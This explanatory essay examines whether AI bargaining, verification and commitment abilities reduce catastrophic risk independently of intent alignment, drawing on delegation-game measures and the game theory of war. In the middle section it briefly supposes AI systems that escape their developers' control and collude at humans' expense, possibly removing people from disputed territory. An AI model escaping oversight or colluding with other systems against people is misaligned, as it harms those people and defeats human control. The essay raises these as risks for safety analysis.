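# AI capabilities that reduce catastrophic risk independently of intent alignment

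## Trying to do what people want, and being able to do it

Some abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems could make a catastrophe less likely for reasons that have little to do with the systems' motives. A system negotiating for a government might know how to make promises that a rival can check. Another might be good at spotting the early signs of a pandemic, or at working out which requests its users would later regret. People who work on AI safety usually treat such abilities as separate from *intent alignment*, the property of a system that is trying to do what its *principal* wants. The principal is the person or group the system acts for.

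A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of whole societies, such as millions of deaths or a collapse that would take generations to recover from. The most extreme are existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI could contribute to either if people misuse it, if competing developers release it carelessly, or if a system pursues aims that nobody gave it. Only the last of these starts with what the system is trying to do, so some catastrophes could happen even if the system had good motives.

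### A claim about motives

The narrow meaning of alignment comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who in 2018 defined an AI system as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He compared it to a human assistant who is doing their best but may misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or not know one of their employer's preferences. Christiano still counts this assistant as aligned.

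In Christiano's example, an assistant believes that its principal likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but the principal prefers oranges. The assistant is trying to get whatever the principal wants, and is only mistaken about what that is. Philosophers would say that it is trying to do what the principal wants *de dicto*, because its aim is to do whatever the principal wants, but not *de re*, because it isn't trying to get oranges, the particular thing the principal wants. Christiano's definition uses the *de dicto* reading.

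Suppose the assistant now learns about the oranges. Its next errand succeeds, so it has become more useful, but its motive hasn't changed. If a different assistant that secretly works for the fruit seller learned the same fact, it would know what to overcharge for. Knowledge makes each assistant better at what it was already trying to do, which is why Christiano treats knowledge and ability as separate from alignment.

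An aligned assistant has a reason to ask before it buys, and asking can prevent some mistakes. But it has to judge how much the choice matters, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be, and it can misjudge these even when it is trying to do what the person wants. Buying the wrong fruit does little harm, but Christiano's list of mistakes an aligned system could make also includes building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

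*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's research programme that he endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, shows how little the definition promises. The programme aims to build assistants that help people who are trying to prevent nuclear wars or dictatorships, rather than assistants that can prevent them. These assistants would help as a team of 1,000 competent humans working for ten years might, only faster and more cheaply. A system trained to avoid catastrophe might still cause one by accident, but the FAQ treats this as more a question about capabilities than about alignment.

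The more familiar fear is of an AI system that has ability without good motives. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano described a future in which an AI system wants paperclips, humanity wants to flourish, and they end up with some compromise. If the AI systems are far more competent than people, he said, the compromise may be almost all paperclips. He also called the comparison of a misaligned system to a bad employee "not that bad". A bad employee does more damage the more able they are, so making an AI system more able does not necessarily make it safer.

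Christiano conceded that his definition is imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and a machine's goal cannot simply be inferred from its training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet most people are not trying to have as many descendants as possible. "What the principal wants" is even harder to define. Other writers define alignment differently. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, defines solving the problem as building superintelligent AI agents and safely obtaining their main benefits without losing control of them. This definition is so broad that much of what Christiano calls competence becomes part of alignment, leaving fewer abilities that could help independently of it.

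### Good aims and good performance

*Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) turns the distinction into two properties that together are meant to guarantee *impact alignment*, Hubinger's term for what people ultimately care about. A system is impact aligned if it takes no actions that we would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic.

One property is intent alignment, which Hubinger defines through the system's *behavioural objective*, roughly the goal that best accounts for everything it does. A system is intent-aligned if it would do nothing catastrophic when pursuing that goal without mistakes. The other property is *capability robustness*, which means that the system performs well by the standard of its own goal and keeps doing so when deployed in conditions unlike those of its training. A system with both properties should behave harmlessly. Harmless behaviour doesn't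 show that a system has both, though, because it could also result from luck or from the system being too weak to do damage.

Hubinger counts a system as intent-aligned if it would do nothing terrible when pursuing its goals perfectly, whereas Christiano requires it to be trying to do what people want. A chess program whose only goal is to win at chess meets Hubinger's definition, although it is hardly trying to do what anybody wants. For most purposes the difference doesn't matter, because under either definition a system with acceptable aims can still perform badly. Abilities that reduce risk independently of intent alignment would have to address those failures.

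A reviewer of Hubinger's post doubted that capability robustness is well defined, citing the case of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. Because the researcher's aims are fine, Hubinger's scheme implies a lack of capability robustness, but the reviewer could not say in what sense the researcher lacks it. The difficulty seems to lie in the word "well". The researcher did badly by the standard of building a safe system, but may have done as well as anyone could with the evidence available. Hubinger's implication needs the first, stricter standard, which no real agent meets in every situation. It is safer to ask whether a system has particular abilities in particular situations than whether it is "capability robust" in general.

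A commenter on the same post expected performance to rise smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, with no clear divide between a system that stays competent in new conditions and one that keeps its intended goal. If so, trying to do what people want and being able to do it may be distinct ideas but still develop together in practice. It would take experiments to find out whether they can be measured separately.

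### What "independently" can mean

The claim that an ability lowers risk "independently of alignment" can mean three different things, and it can be true in one sense but not in another.

These capabilities help even when alignment has succeeded. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives an example in which two countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Both succeed in aligning their systems, which stay under their operators' control. In the hopeful version, the systems help the operators broker a treaty, and peace follows. In the darker version, the countries go to war, and the side with the more powerful AGI wins and sets up a world government.

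The darker version might come about because a government wanted the war, in which case improving the machines' abilities would not help much. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, which introduces a series of essays from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, sets that possibility aside. It considers only *unendorsed* conflict, which results from a sequence of decisions that none of the systems' principals would endorse after proper reflection. Suppose that both governments would have preferred the treaty, but their systems failed to find terms that each side could trust the other to keep. Better bargaining ability would then have averted a war that alignment left possible. The essay also requires that alignment be insufficient even when combined with the abilities that aligned systems would very likely have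 anyway, because research on an ability that was certain to appear regardless would not prevent any wars, even if the ability itself did.

The ability to verify another system's claims can help even after alignment has failed. Two AI systems that have escaped their developers' control and want incompatible things could each destroy much of what the other holds, along with the people who live there. If each can verify what the other says about its strength, they have a better chance of dividing the territory without a fight. People would not get the future they wanted, but more of them might survive. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds a grimmer reason to care about such cases, since preventing conflict could make outcomes worse than extinction less likely. But two systems able to trust each other might also divide the territory by first removing the people from it. The group acknowledges that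 better cooperation could help AI systems collude at humans' expense, and leaves the problem outside its analysis. So an ability that is plainly good between two loyal assistants may be good or bad between two disloyal systems, depending on whether people are in their way.

*Research on it does not change what the system is trying to do.* Say that engineers equip a purchasing agent with a way to make binding conditional promises: payment goes out automatically if the goods pass inspection. The agent wants low prices and sound goods exactly as much as it did before. It can now make deals that distrust would have killed. The field of Cooperative AI, as the Center on Long-Term Risk describes it, has this character. It tries to help agents cooperate more effectively while holding their preferences fixed, and making them kinder is no part of its purpose. (There is one wrinkle. A self-interested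 principal might use a binding promise to commit itself to building a kind agent. The agent's preferences would then differ from what they would have been, but the ability at work belongs to the principal.)

Unlike the other two claims, this one describes only the research, not the risk. Research on faster malware, for example, also leaves a system's goals unchanged. Anyone who recommends work on an ability therefore has to show separately that it lowers risk, and say whether it does so when alignment succeeds, when it fails, or both.

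The Center on Long-Term Risk's list of technical ways to reduce conflict includes both abilities and changes to what a system wants. Tools that let systems inspect one another are abilities. So is a better understanding of human preferences, such as one that corrects for the "fixed-pie error", people's habit of assuming that one side's gain must be the other's loss. That resembles telling the assistant about the oranges. But the list also includes choosing training environments that do not encourage spite, a desire to see others do worse. This choice might help even if alignment failed in every other respect, but it works by changing what the system wants, so it belongs with the abilities only because it is aimed at the same harm.

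### How two well-served principals can both lose

Much of the argument about cooperation uses a few terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. To introduce them, suppose two fishing companies, North and South, share a bay, and each lets an AI system set its catch. Each system's only goal is to earn as much as possible for its owner. It can either hold back, which preserves the stock of fish, or overfish. In each cell of the table, the first number is North's profit and the second is South's.

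| | South holds back | South overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **North holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **North overfishes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If South holds back, North earns 3 by holding back too and 5 by overfishing. If South overfishes, North earns nothing by holding back and 1 by overfishing. So North earns more by overfishing whatever South does. The same is true for South, so both overfish and each earns 1, although each could have earned 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call any situation with this structure a *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

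The result is an *equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which neither party can do better by changing only its own choice. It is the only equilibrium in the table. If both were holding back, either could go from 3 to 5 by overfishing. If only one were overfishing, the other could go from 0 to 1 by doing the same. An equilibrium is stable, but it isn't necessarily a good outcome.

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Going from 1 each to 3 each qualifies, but going from 1 each to 5 for North and nothing for South does not, because South loses even though the total rises from 2 to 5. Jesse Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, uses this idea to define costly conflict as an outcome to which all the parties would have preferred some other. Mutual overfishing fits the definition, and so would most wars. This raises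 what Clifton calls the inefficiency puzzle, the question of why intelligent and rational parties would act in ways that leave them all worse off than they could be.

The two systems in the bay overfish because neither can bind itself to hold back. Suppose each could sign a promise, enforced by software, to hold back if and only if the other signs too. If both sign, each company earns 3. If either refuses, both systems overfish and each company earns 1. Signing can't hurt, and it helps whenever the other side signs. The promise gives the systems a new option without changing the numbers in the table or each system's goal of earning as much as possible for its owner.

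In real disputes, the parties may not know each other's payoffs, and if they expect to meet again, fear of retaliation can sometimes make them hold back without any promise. The table also leaves out everyone who is not a party. If the two companies were instead sellers in the same town, "holding back" could stand for charging a high price and "overfishing" for undercutting the rival. Moving from 1 each to 3 each would still be a Pareto improvement for the companies, but their customers would pay higher prices.

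An alignment researcher who studied North's system would ask whether it is really trying to serve North, how its training gave it that aim, and whether the aim would survive in a situation that the training never covered. Someone working on the capabilities discussed here would take the aim as given and ask whether the system can check South's reported catch, whether it can make a promise that South has reason to believe, and whether it understands that North's owners also care about the bay twenty years from now. Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), a map of the work needed for AI to turn out well, also puts alignment and competence on separate branches, with another branch for coping with AI's effects on the world. Researchers still disagree about which branch is more urgent.

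Most AI research already goes into making systems more competent in general, and a misaligned system would benefit from that competence too. The case for extra work therefore has to pick out particular abilities and bring them forward relative to dangerous ones, a policy known as *differential development*. *AI tools for existential security*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes that case for applications that reduce existential risk. Some of the steps it proposes are mundane, such as building a tool's user interface in advance so that people can use the tool as soon as the underlying AI is good enough. It also points out that one group can often speed up a beneficial application by itself, whereas delaying a dangerous one may need everybody's agreement.

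## Measuring alignment and capability separately

Both fishing companies earned less than they could have, even though neither had a disloyal AI system. We need to score aims and ability separately to work out how much each contributes to such a loss. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) proposes a way to do this.

In a *delegation game*, several people each hand all their decisions to their own AI agent. Each combination of the agents' actions gives payoffs to both the agents and the people. The agents' payoffs determine how they behave, while the people's payoffs determine how good the result is. An agent can fail the person it represents because its preferences differ from that person's or because it is bad at pursuing its own preferences. A group of agents can also fail because their preferences clash or because they cannot work together, so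 there are four things to measure, two for individual agents and two for the group.

### Two cars and one fast road

Sourbut and colleagues illustrate the idea with two self-driving cars, each carrying a passenger, that choose between an autobahn (A) and a beachfront road (B). A car's payoff is 6 for route A and 2 for route B. If both cars choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on A or 2 on B. The first number in each cell is car 1's payoff.

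| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Suppose for now that each car has exactly the same payoffs as its passenger, so it serves them perfectly, and that neither car makes mistakes in reasoning. If car 2 takes A, car 1 gets 3 on A and 2 on B. If car 2 takes B, car 1 gets 6 on A and 0 on B. Car 1 therefore does better on A whatever car 2 does. The same is true for car 2, so both take A and each gets 3.

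Unlike in the fishing example, no other cell is better for both cars. If car 2 moved to B, the average payoff would rise from 3 to 4, but car 2's own payoff would fall from 3 to 2. The cars could instead toss a coin, with the winner taking A and the loser taking B. Each car can then expect ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4, so both prefer the toss to sharing the autobahn. But after the toss, the loser gets 2 by keeping to the agreement and 3 by breaking it, so both cars end up on A again unless something binds the loser to the result.

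The cars also need to share one coin. If each tossed its own, they would often choose the same road and average only 2.75. Even with the best weighting, which sends each car onto A 80% of the time, separate coins give only 3.2. To get from 3 to 4, the cars need a way to bind themselves to a joint plan, which they can only have as a pair. They can do this without better aims or better reasoning.

In the original example, the passengers have different preferences from their cars:

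| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

The cars still follow their own payoffs and both take A, which leaves the passengers with 2 and 3. But the first passenger never does worse on B than on A, and the second never does worse on A than on B. If each car chose its passenger's safer road, car 1 would take B, car 2 would take A, and the passengers would get 4 and 6. No other outcome gives them a higher average, and the cars could reach this one without negotiating.

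Better alignment would therefore solve the whole problem for these passengers, but it could not help in the first version because the cars were already perfectly aligned. The coin toss helps in both versions, and would raise the second set of passengers' expected payoffs from 2 and 3 to 3.5 and 4.5 even though their cars do not share their preferences.

### The four measures

Sourbut and colleagues rescale payoffs before comparing them, because the same preferences can be written with different numbers, much as the same temperature can be written in Celsius or Fahrenheit. They subtract a constant from each set of payoffs and divide the result by its overall size. In their experiments, the constant is the average payoff across all outcomes, and the size is the square root of the sum of the squares. Two sets of payoffs are identical after rescaling only if they express the same preferences.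 The size of agent i's payoffs, mᵢ, indicates how much is at stake for that agent.

**Individual alignment** is how close an agent's preferences are to its principal's. If uᵢ stands for the agent's rescaled payoffs and ûᵢ for the principal's, then

IAᵢ = 1 − ½ ‖ûᵢ − uᵢ‖

where the double bars stand for the size of the difference. The score is 1 if the two have identical preferences and 0 if they have exactly opposite ones. Every outcome counts, including those that the agents would never choose. Counting only the outcomes that rational agents might reach would let the agents' abilities affect the alignment score, which is what the measure is meant to avoid. For the passengers in the second table, a simpler definition of size (the largest single entry) gives the first car a score of 1/3 and the second car 5/6.

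**Individual capability** is how well an agent does by its own standard, given what the others do:

ICᵢ = (payoff achieved − worst available) / (best available − worst available)

If car 2 is on A, car 1 can get 3 by taking A or 2 by taking B. If car 1 takes A nine times out of ten, it averages 2.9 and scores 0.9. A car whose goals give no weight to its passenger's interests can still score 1.

Both measures take the agent's payoffs as given, so their results depend heavily on where those payoffs come from. Someone who inferred them from what Christiano's apple-buying assistant buys might conclude that the assistant wants its principal to have apples, and would count a mistaken belief as a failure of alignment.

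**Collective alignment** is how similar the agents' preferences are to each other. It compares each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the group's average payoff. If μ stands for the imaginary agent's payoffs, suitably rescaled, then

CA = 1 − Σᵢ (mᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼ) ‖μ − uᵢ‖

The score is 1 minus the average distance between the real agents and the imaginary one, with more weight on agents that have more at stake. It is 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences. With the simpler definition of size, the two cars score 1/3. Both want to avoid sharing the beachfront road, but each wants the autobahn to itself.

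**Collective capability** is how much better the agents do together than they would if each simply pursued its own interest. It needs three reference points. Let H be the highest average payoff the agents could reach, and E the average in their worst equilibrium if they all reason perfectly. Let F be the worst average that could result if they make mistakes as large as their individual capability scores allow. CC is then the number for which the agents are sure to achieve an average of at least

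F + CC × (H − E)

For the cars, H is 4 and E is 3, and F is also 3 because they make no mistakes. If both take A, CC is 0. If a binding coin toss brings the average to 4, CC is 1. If the loser honoured the toss only half the time, and both cars took A otherwise, the average would be 3.5 and CC would be 0.5. The measure adapts the *price of anarchy*, which compares the best possible outcome with the worst equilibrium. The worst equilibrium matters because even agents with identical goals can get stuck in a bad one, like two friends waiting for each other in different cafés.

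### Perfect agents, almost total loss

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent, meaning that any one can take any value from 0 to 1 while the other three stay fixed. The proof is mostly by construction. Capability describes how the agents play, so they vary it by supposing that the agents play better or worse with the same payoffs. They vary individual alignment by changing the people's payoffs but not the agents'. To vary collective alignment, they change the agents' payoffs and then adjust the people's so that each agent stays as close to its principal as before.

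An engineer cannot rewrite people's payoffs, and training that makes an agent more capable might also change its preferences. The result therefore shows that alignment and capability can differ, but not how often they do. The proof is consistent with the two improving together as AI systems get better.

A second, more troubling result in the paper, Lemma 2, shows that perfect individual alignment and perfect individual capability can coexist with an almost total loss of welfare. The proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with extreme payoffs. Suppose North and South now earn 99 each if both hold back and 1 each if both overfish, while a company that overfishes alone earns 100 and leaves the other with nothing. Each system still does slightly better by overfishing, whatever the other does, so both companies earn 1 when they could have earned 99. More extreme payoffs can bring the share of welfare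 lost arbitrarily close to 100%.

Making the agents' preferences more similar does not necessarily help either. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two travellers each name a sum of money and both receive the lower of the two sums. Whoever named less also gets a small bonus, and the other pays a small fine. Each can gain by slightly undercutting the other, so in the only equilibrium both name the lowest sum allowed. If the range of possible sums is wide, the bonus is small compared with the money at stake, so the travellers want almost the same thing. Sourbut and colleagues show that as the range grows, collective alignment and the share of welfare lost both approach 1.

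Small mistakes can be just as harmful. Suppose two agents would earn 100 each if both chose A, but both choose B and earn 0.99 each. An agent that switched alone would earn 1 by choosing A or nothing by choosing a third option, C. Each agent therefore scores 0.99 for individual capability, because the score is based only on what an agent could have earned by changing its own action, even though each earns less than 1% of what it would have earned if both had chosen A.

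More recent papers argue that such results matter for real AI systems. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a system can fully meet a specification of good individual behaviour and still take part in harmful collective dynamics.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects evidence from groups of AI agents. In one study, changing the order in which the agents interacted substantially altered their collective decisions, even though the models and prompts stayed the same. The paper acknowledges that none of its studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Lemma 2 proves that loyal, competent agents can fail together, but these studies cannot show that this has happened.

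### How much the people can lose

The paper's main result, Theorem 1, limits how far the people can fall short of the best average payoff available to them. Write P for that best average and Q for the average they actually get. For n people,

P − Q ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ m̂ᵢ (1 − IAᵢ) + r [(E − F) + (1 − CC)(H − E)] + R

The first term is the loss from misaligned agents. It adds up each agent's misalignment, giving more weight to agents whose principals have more at stake (m̂ᵢ). The constant K converts the overall distance between two sets of preferences into the largest possible gap between them on any single outcome.

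The terms in square brackets are the losses from limited ability. E − F is how much the agents could lose through their individual mistakes, and (1 − CC)(H − E) is the part of the possible gains from cooperation that they fail to secure. Both are in the agents' units, so r converts them into the people's. The remainder, R, covers cases in which this exchange rate differs between pairs of person and agent.

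For the cars whose passengers share their payoffs, alignment is perfect, nobody makes mistakes and the exchange rate is 1 for both pairs. Only the cooperation term remains, so the bound becomes (1 − CC) × (4 − 3). With no collective capability (CC = 0), the passengers can lose at most 1, which is exactly what they lose by getting 3 instead of 4.

To see what R does, suppose the second passenger is rushing to hospital, so all her payoffs are three times her car's. Tripling every number leaves her preferences unchanged, so her car is still perfectly aligned. If her car gets the autobahn to itself, the passengers receive 2 and 18, an average of 10. If the other car gets it, they receive 6 each. The cars' own payoffs average 4 either way, so they may toss a fair coin, which gives the passengers 8 on average. Perfect alignment, reasoning and cooperation guarantee only that no passenger could do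 better without another doing worse. To achieve the highest average, the agents also have to weigh their principals' interests correctly against each other.

Collective alignment affects the bound only through R, but it also limits the average payoff the players can reach. Each car would get 6 if it had the autobahn to itself, but the best average the cars can reach is 4. A separate bound caps this gap at (K/n) Σᵢ mᵢ (1 − CA), which is exactly 2 with the simpler definition of size. No improvement in the cars' abilities within this game can close the gap, because they cannot both have the autobahn to themselves.

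Sourbut and colleagues conclude that solving all four problems is in general necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. It is necessary only for guaranteeing them, since a misaligned agent may happen to do what its principal wants. The bound also doesn't imply that improving one ability always helps. If both cars had payoffs exactly opposite to their passengers', a binding agreement would help the cars reach the joint outcome that is best for them and worst for the passengers.

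### Testing the measures on random games

To check the bounds, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time from 0 to 1 and held the others at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each, found the outcomes consistent with the chosen capability scores, and averaged the people's welfare over them. Welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. They also tested games with up to about 1,000 outcomes and held the other measures at values from 0 to 1. The pattern persisted, but the bounds became looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were low.

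No AI system played these games. The researchers used the capability scores to select which outcomes to count, so it isn't surprising that higher scores went with better results. The simulations are a useful check on the mathematics, but the finding that alignment mattered more may not hold for real agents, whose games could have vastly more outcomes and make coordination much harder.

The researchers also tried to estimate the four scores from a limited sample of outcomes, using 100 random games of various sizes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because it only requires comparing the agents' payoffs with the people's in the sampled outcomes. Estimating capability requires knowing what else the agents could have achieved, which they may never reveal. If the two cars took A every day, an observer would see a payoff of 3 each time and have no evidence that 4 was possible.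 The method also requires observing the agents acting both separately and together, and even then it gives only upper limits on their capability.

Alignment was easy to estimate partly because the researchers could see the agents' payoffs. Nobody can see a real AI system's payoffs directly. For real systems, capability may well be easier to measure than alignment, since testers can at least set tasks with known best answers.

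### What the model leaves out

Delegation games give each person exactly one agent, but *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) considers a user who can draw on many imperfectly aligned agents. If each agent's preferences are the user's plus some random error, the average over enough agents comes close to what the user wants. This result assumes that the errors are independent, and agents trained in similar ways could easily share errors. An agent might also hand work on to other agents, and a single alignment score would not show which link in that chain had gone wrong. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) breaks the gap between the last agent's objective and the original principal's welfare into a sum of gaps, one for each link.

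The games also happen only once. If the cars met every morning, they could take turns on the autobahn and average 4 each without tossing a coin. Similarly, in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026), agents that scheduled appliance use on people's behalf learned to alternate in the basic scenario. But the designers had added a bonus for cooperating to the agents' rewards. In a delegation game, that would count as a change in the agents' preferences, even though the result looks like better cooperation.

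Capability can also change which situations an agent gets into, whereas a delegation game fixes them in advance. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that a somewhat misaligned but highly capable agent may be worth employing if it gives its principal access to better opportunities. By the same reasoning, a principal might be right to turn down an agent whose judgement they trust if it would keep running into worse problems than they would face alone.

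The people in these games do nothing, so they never have to tell their agents what they want. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) studies what happens when they do, and finds that honesty is a user's best policy exactly when an honest report leads the agent to the best action that any report could produce. Suppose a bidding agent may offer at most 40% of the value its user reports, and the best bid for an item worth 100 is 50. An honest user gets a bid of 40, while one who claims the item is worth 125 gets a bid of 50. When Dube imposed a cap of this kind on language models from five providers, users could gain by exaggerating with every model. Users' reports are therefore the wrong standard for judging such agents.

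Average welfare is also a debatable measure. It treats 100 for one person and nothing for another as equal to 50 each, which is an odd standard for anyone worried about catastrophe, and it assumes that one person's gains can be compared with another's. Sourbut and colleagues note that their concepts do not depend heavily on using the average. For the agents, whose "welfare" may not mean anything, they suggest thinking of cooperation as mutual gains, which can be identified without comparing one agent's payoffs with another's.

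Collective capability measures only what the agents achieve, not how, which is its most serious limitation as a guide to choosing research. Two cars could score 1 because they can make binding promises, because they follow a custom of taking turns, or because a traffic light keeps one of them off the autobahn. Only the first is clearly an ability of the cars, and a low score does not show which of these is missing. Researchers can learn more by testing specific mechanisms, as *CoopEval* (2026) does when it lets language-model agents vote on payment contracts or delegate their moves to a mediator.

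## Why capable agents may still fight, and which abilities prevent it

The inefficiency puzzle, the question of why rational parties act in ways that leave them all worse off, comes from the study of war. Two governments that could foresee roughly how a war would end could agree on that result in advance and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why even rational leaders who take the losses into account sometimes fail to reach such an agreement. He set aside irrational leaders and leaders who leave the suffering to others, though they may explain many real wars. The obstacles he found would therefore remain even if machines that never made reasoning mistakes replaced the leaders.

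### Why a better deal almost always exists

In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. Either can choose war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls these splits the *bargaining range*.

More generally, suppose A would win a war with probability p, and war would do damage worth a fraction c of the prize to A and a fraction d to B. Both sides then prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c and p + d. If A grows stronger, the range moves in A's favour but gets no narrower. Its width is c + d, the total damage, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The result assumes that the prize is divisible, that neither side prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share of the same average value, and that neither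 enjoys the other's losses, since spite narrows the range.

Building on Fearon's work, Clifton lists the reasons why rational AI systems might miss such a deal, and argues that the list is complete apart from a few implausible cases. The argument starts from a theorem that agents always have an efficient equilibrium available if they have no secrets, can make binding conditional promises and can settle disputes by lottery. If a dispute has no efficient equilibrium, then some agent is hiding something, some agent can't make a binding promise, or the agents can neither divide the prize nor draw lots for it. If an efficient equilibrium exists and the agents fight anyway, they have failed to coordinate on it.

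*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. This objection matters more to historians than to designers of AI systems, because removing a necessary condition prevents a war even if nobody could have predicted that war.

### When one side's strength is hidden

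Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and each loses 10 if they fight, whoever wins. B is either strong, with a 60% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance. Only B knows which. A makes a single offer, and B accepts it or fights. A strong B expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war, so it accepts nothing less than 50, while a weak B expects 20 − 10 = 10 and will accept as little as 10. A expects 40 − 10 = 30 from fighting a strong B.

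Only offers of 10 and 50 make sense for A, because anything in between gives up more than 10 and still fails to satisfy a strong B.

| | B is weak | B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| **A offers 10** | B accepts, A keeps 90 | B fights, A expects 30 |
| **A offers 50** | B accepts, A keeps 50 | B accepts, A keeps 50 |

Let q be the probability A assigns to B being weak. The low offer gives A an average of 90q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 60q, and the high offer gives it 50 for certain, so the low offer is better if q > 1/3. If A thinks the two kinds of B are equally likely, it expects 60 from the low offer and makes that offer. Half the time, the result is a war that destroys 20. A more intelligent A with the same information would make the same offer.

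A has little reason to believe B when B says it is strong, because a weak B would say the same in order to raise its share from 10 to 50. Fearon shows that in a model of this kind, statements alone generally do not change the risk of war. In July 1914, for example, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because the German government had expected some bluster whatever Russia intended. States can make themselves more believable with signals that a bluffer would be unwilling to send, such as mobilising troops, but these signals can convince a rival because they create a real risk of war.

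If B can prove its strength, A offers 50 or slightly more to a strong B and 10 to a weak one, and neither fights. If B is equally likely to be strong or weak, A's expected payoff rises from 60 to 70, and A can share some of the gain with a strong B.

A may not need to demand proof, because once strong Bs can reveal their strength, A can treat silence as a sign of weakness. If there are many degrees of strength, the strongest reveal themselves first, then the next strongest do so to avoid being mistaken for weaker ones, and so on down the scale. Economists call this *unravelling*, and it can hurt a weak B. If A had thought a weak B unlikely, with q below 1/3, it would have offered 50 to either kind, so a weak B loses 40 when proof becomes possible.

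States already let inspectors count missiles, but they have much more trouble proving their willingness to fight, which depends on the minds of leaders. Clifton suggests that an AI system could let a rival inspect a copy of it. A commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of ways AI systems might bind themselves, describes how this could work even if neither system could interpret the other's internals. Each would run the other through invented situations, including one with an opportunity for betrayal, and see what it did. Governments can't test each other's leaders repeatedly in the same crisis.

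### Secrets that an inspection would expose

Sometimes a strong party has good reason to refuse inspection. Just before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and a better idea of how well its own reformed army would fight, but it could not correct the Russian estimate. Russia would have dismissed a boast, and revealing enough of Japan's war plan to be convincing would have made the plan less likely to work.

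DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, model this problem by giving one country a hidden weak point. In the running example, suppose B's weak point is in one of two places. If A launches a surprise attack on the right place, A gains 5 and B loses 30, whether or not they also go to war. If A attacks the wrong place, it loses 8. A would lose 1.5 on average by guessing, so it leaves the weak point alone. But inspectors sent to measure B's strength would also find the weak point, and A would then attack it. Even if A gave B 70 of the prize, the most A would concede to avoid a war, B would have only 40 left after the attack. A strong B can expect 50 by refusing the inspection and fighting, so it refuses. A can therefore no longer infer from a refusal that B is weak, and the unravelling stops.

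The proposed solution is *conditional disclosure*. Each side chooses a device, which is a rule that determines what that side reveals and how it acts, depending on the other side's rule. B's device reveals everything if A's device commits A not to exploit the weak point and to accept an agreed settlement. Otherwise it reveals nothing and B fights. The settlement could be a lottery with the same odds as the war. A strong B would win the lottery 60% of the time, so B would expect 60 and A 40, each 10 more than they would get by fighting.

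DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a *folk theorem*, a statement of which results agents can sustain in equilibrium. With these devices, agents can sustain any result that some joint plan could produce, provided that each agent, whatever its private information, gets at least what it could secure if the others united to punish it. Those results include efficient ones, in which nobody fights. Earlier work that did not allow verified disclosure also required that nobody could gain by lying. The plan "50 for a strong B and 10 for a weak one" fails that requirement because a weak B would claim to be strong. If B's device can reveal only the truth or nothing, B cannot lie and the plan can work. The theorem shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but not that the agents will choose it over other equilibria.

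Conditional disclosure is hard for states because human inspectors remember what they have seen. AI agents could instead put copies of themselves in a secure box, a sealed computing environment in which the copies read each other's code. The copies would report only what both devices allow. If a copy tried to send anything else, the box would delete its contents.

### Promises that survive a change in strength

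Two sides that know everything about each other may still be unable to trust a deal. Suppose A and B divide a prize of 100 this year and another next year, and the winner of a war this year would take both. B would win a war this year 80% of the time, but A will have new weapons by next year and would then win 80% of the time. War costs each side 10.

Next year B would expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from fighting, so A will offer it 10. This year A can offer at most the whole 100. Peace is therefore worth at most 110 to B, while war now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150, so B attacks. A expects only 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 from this war and would rather have given B 160 of the 200 and kept 40. But A would have to hand over 100 this year and promise another 60 next year, when it will be strong enough to refuse.

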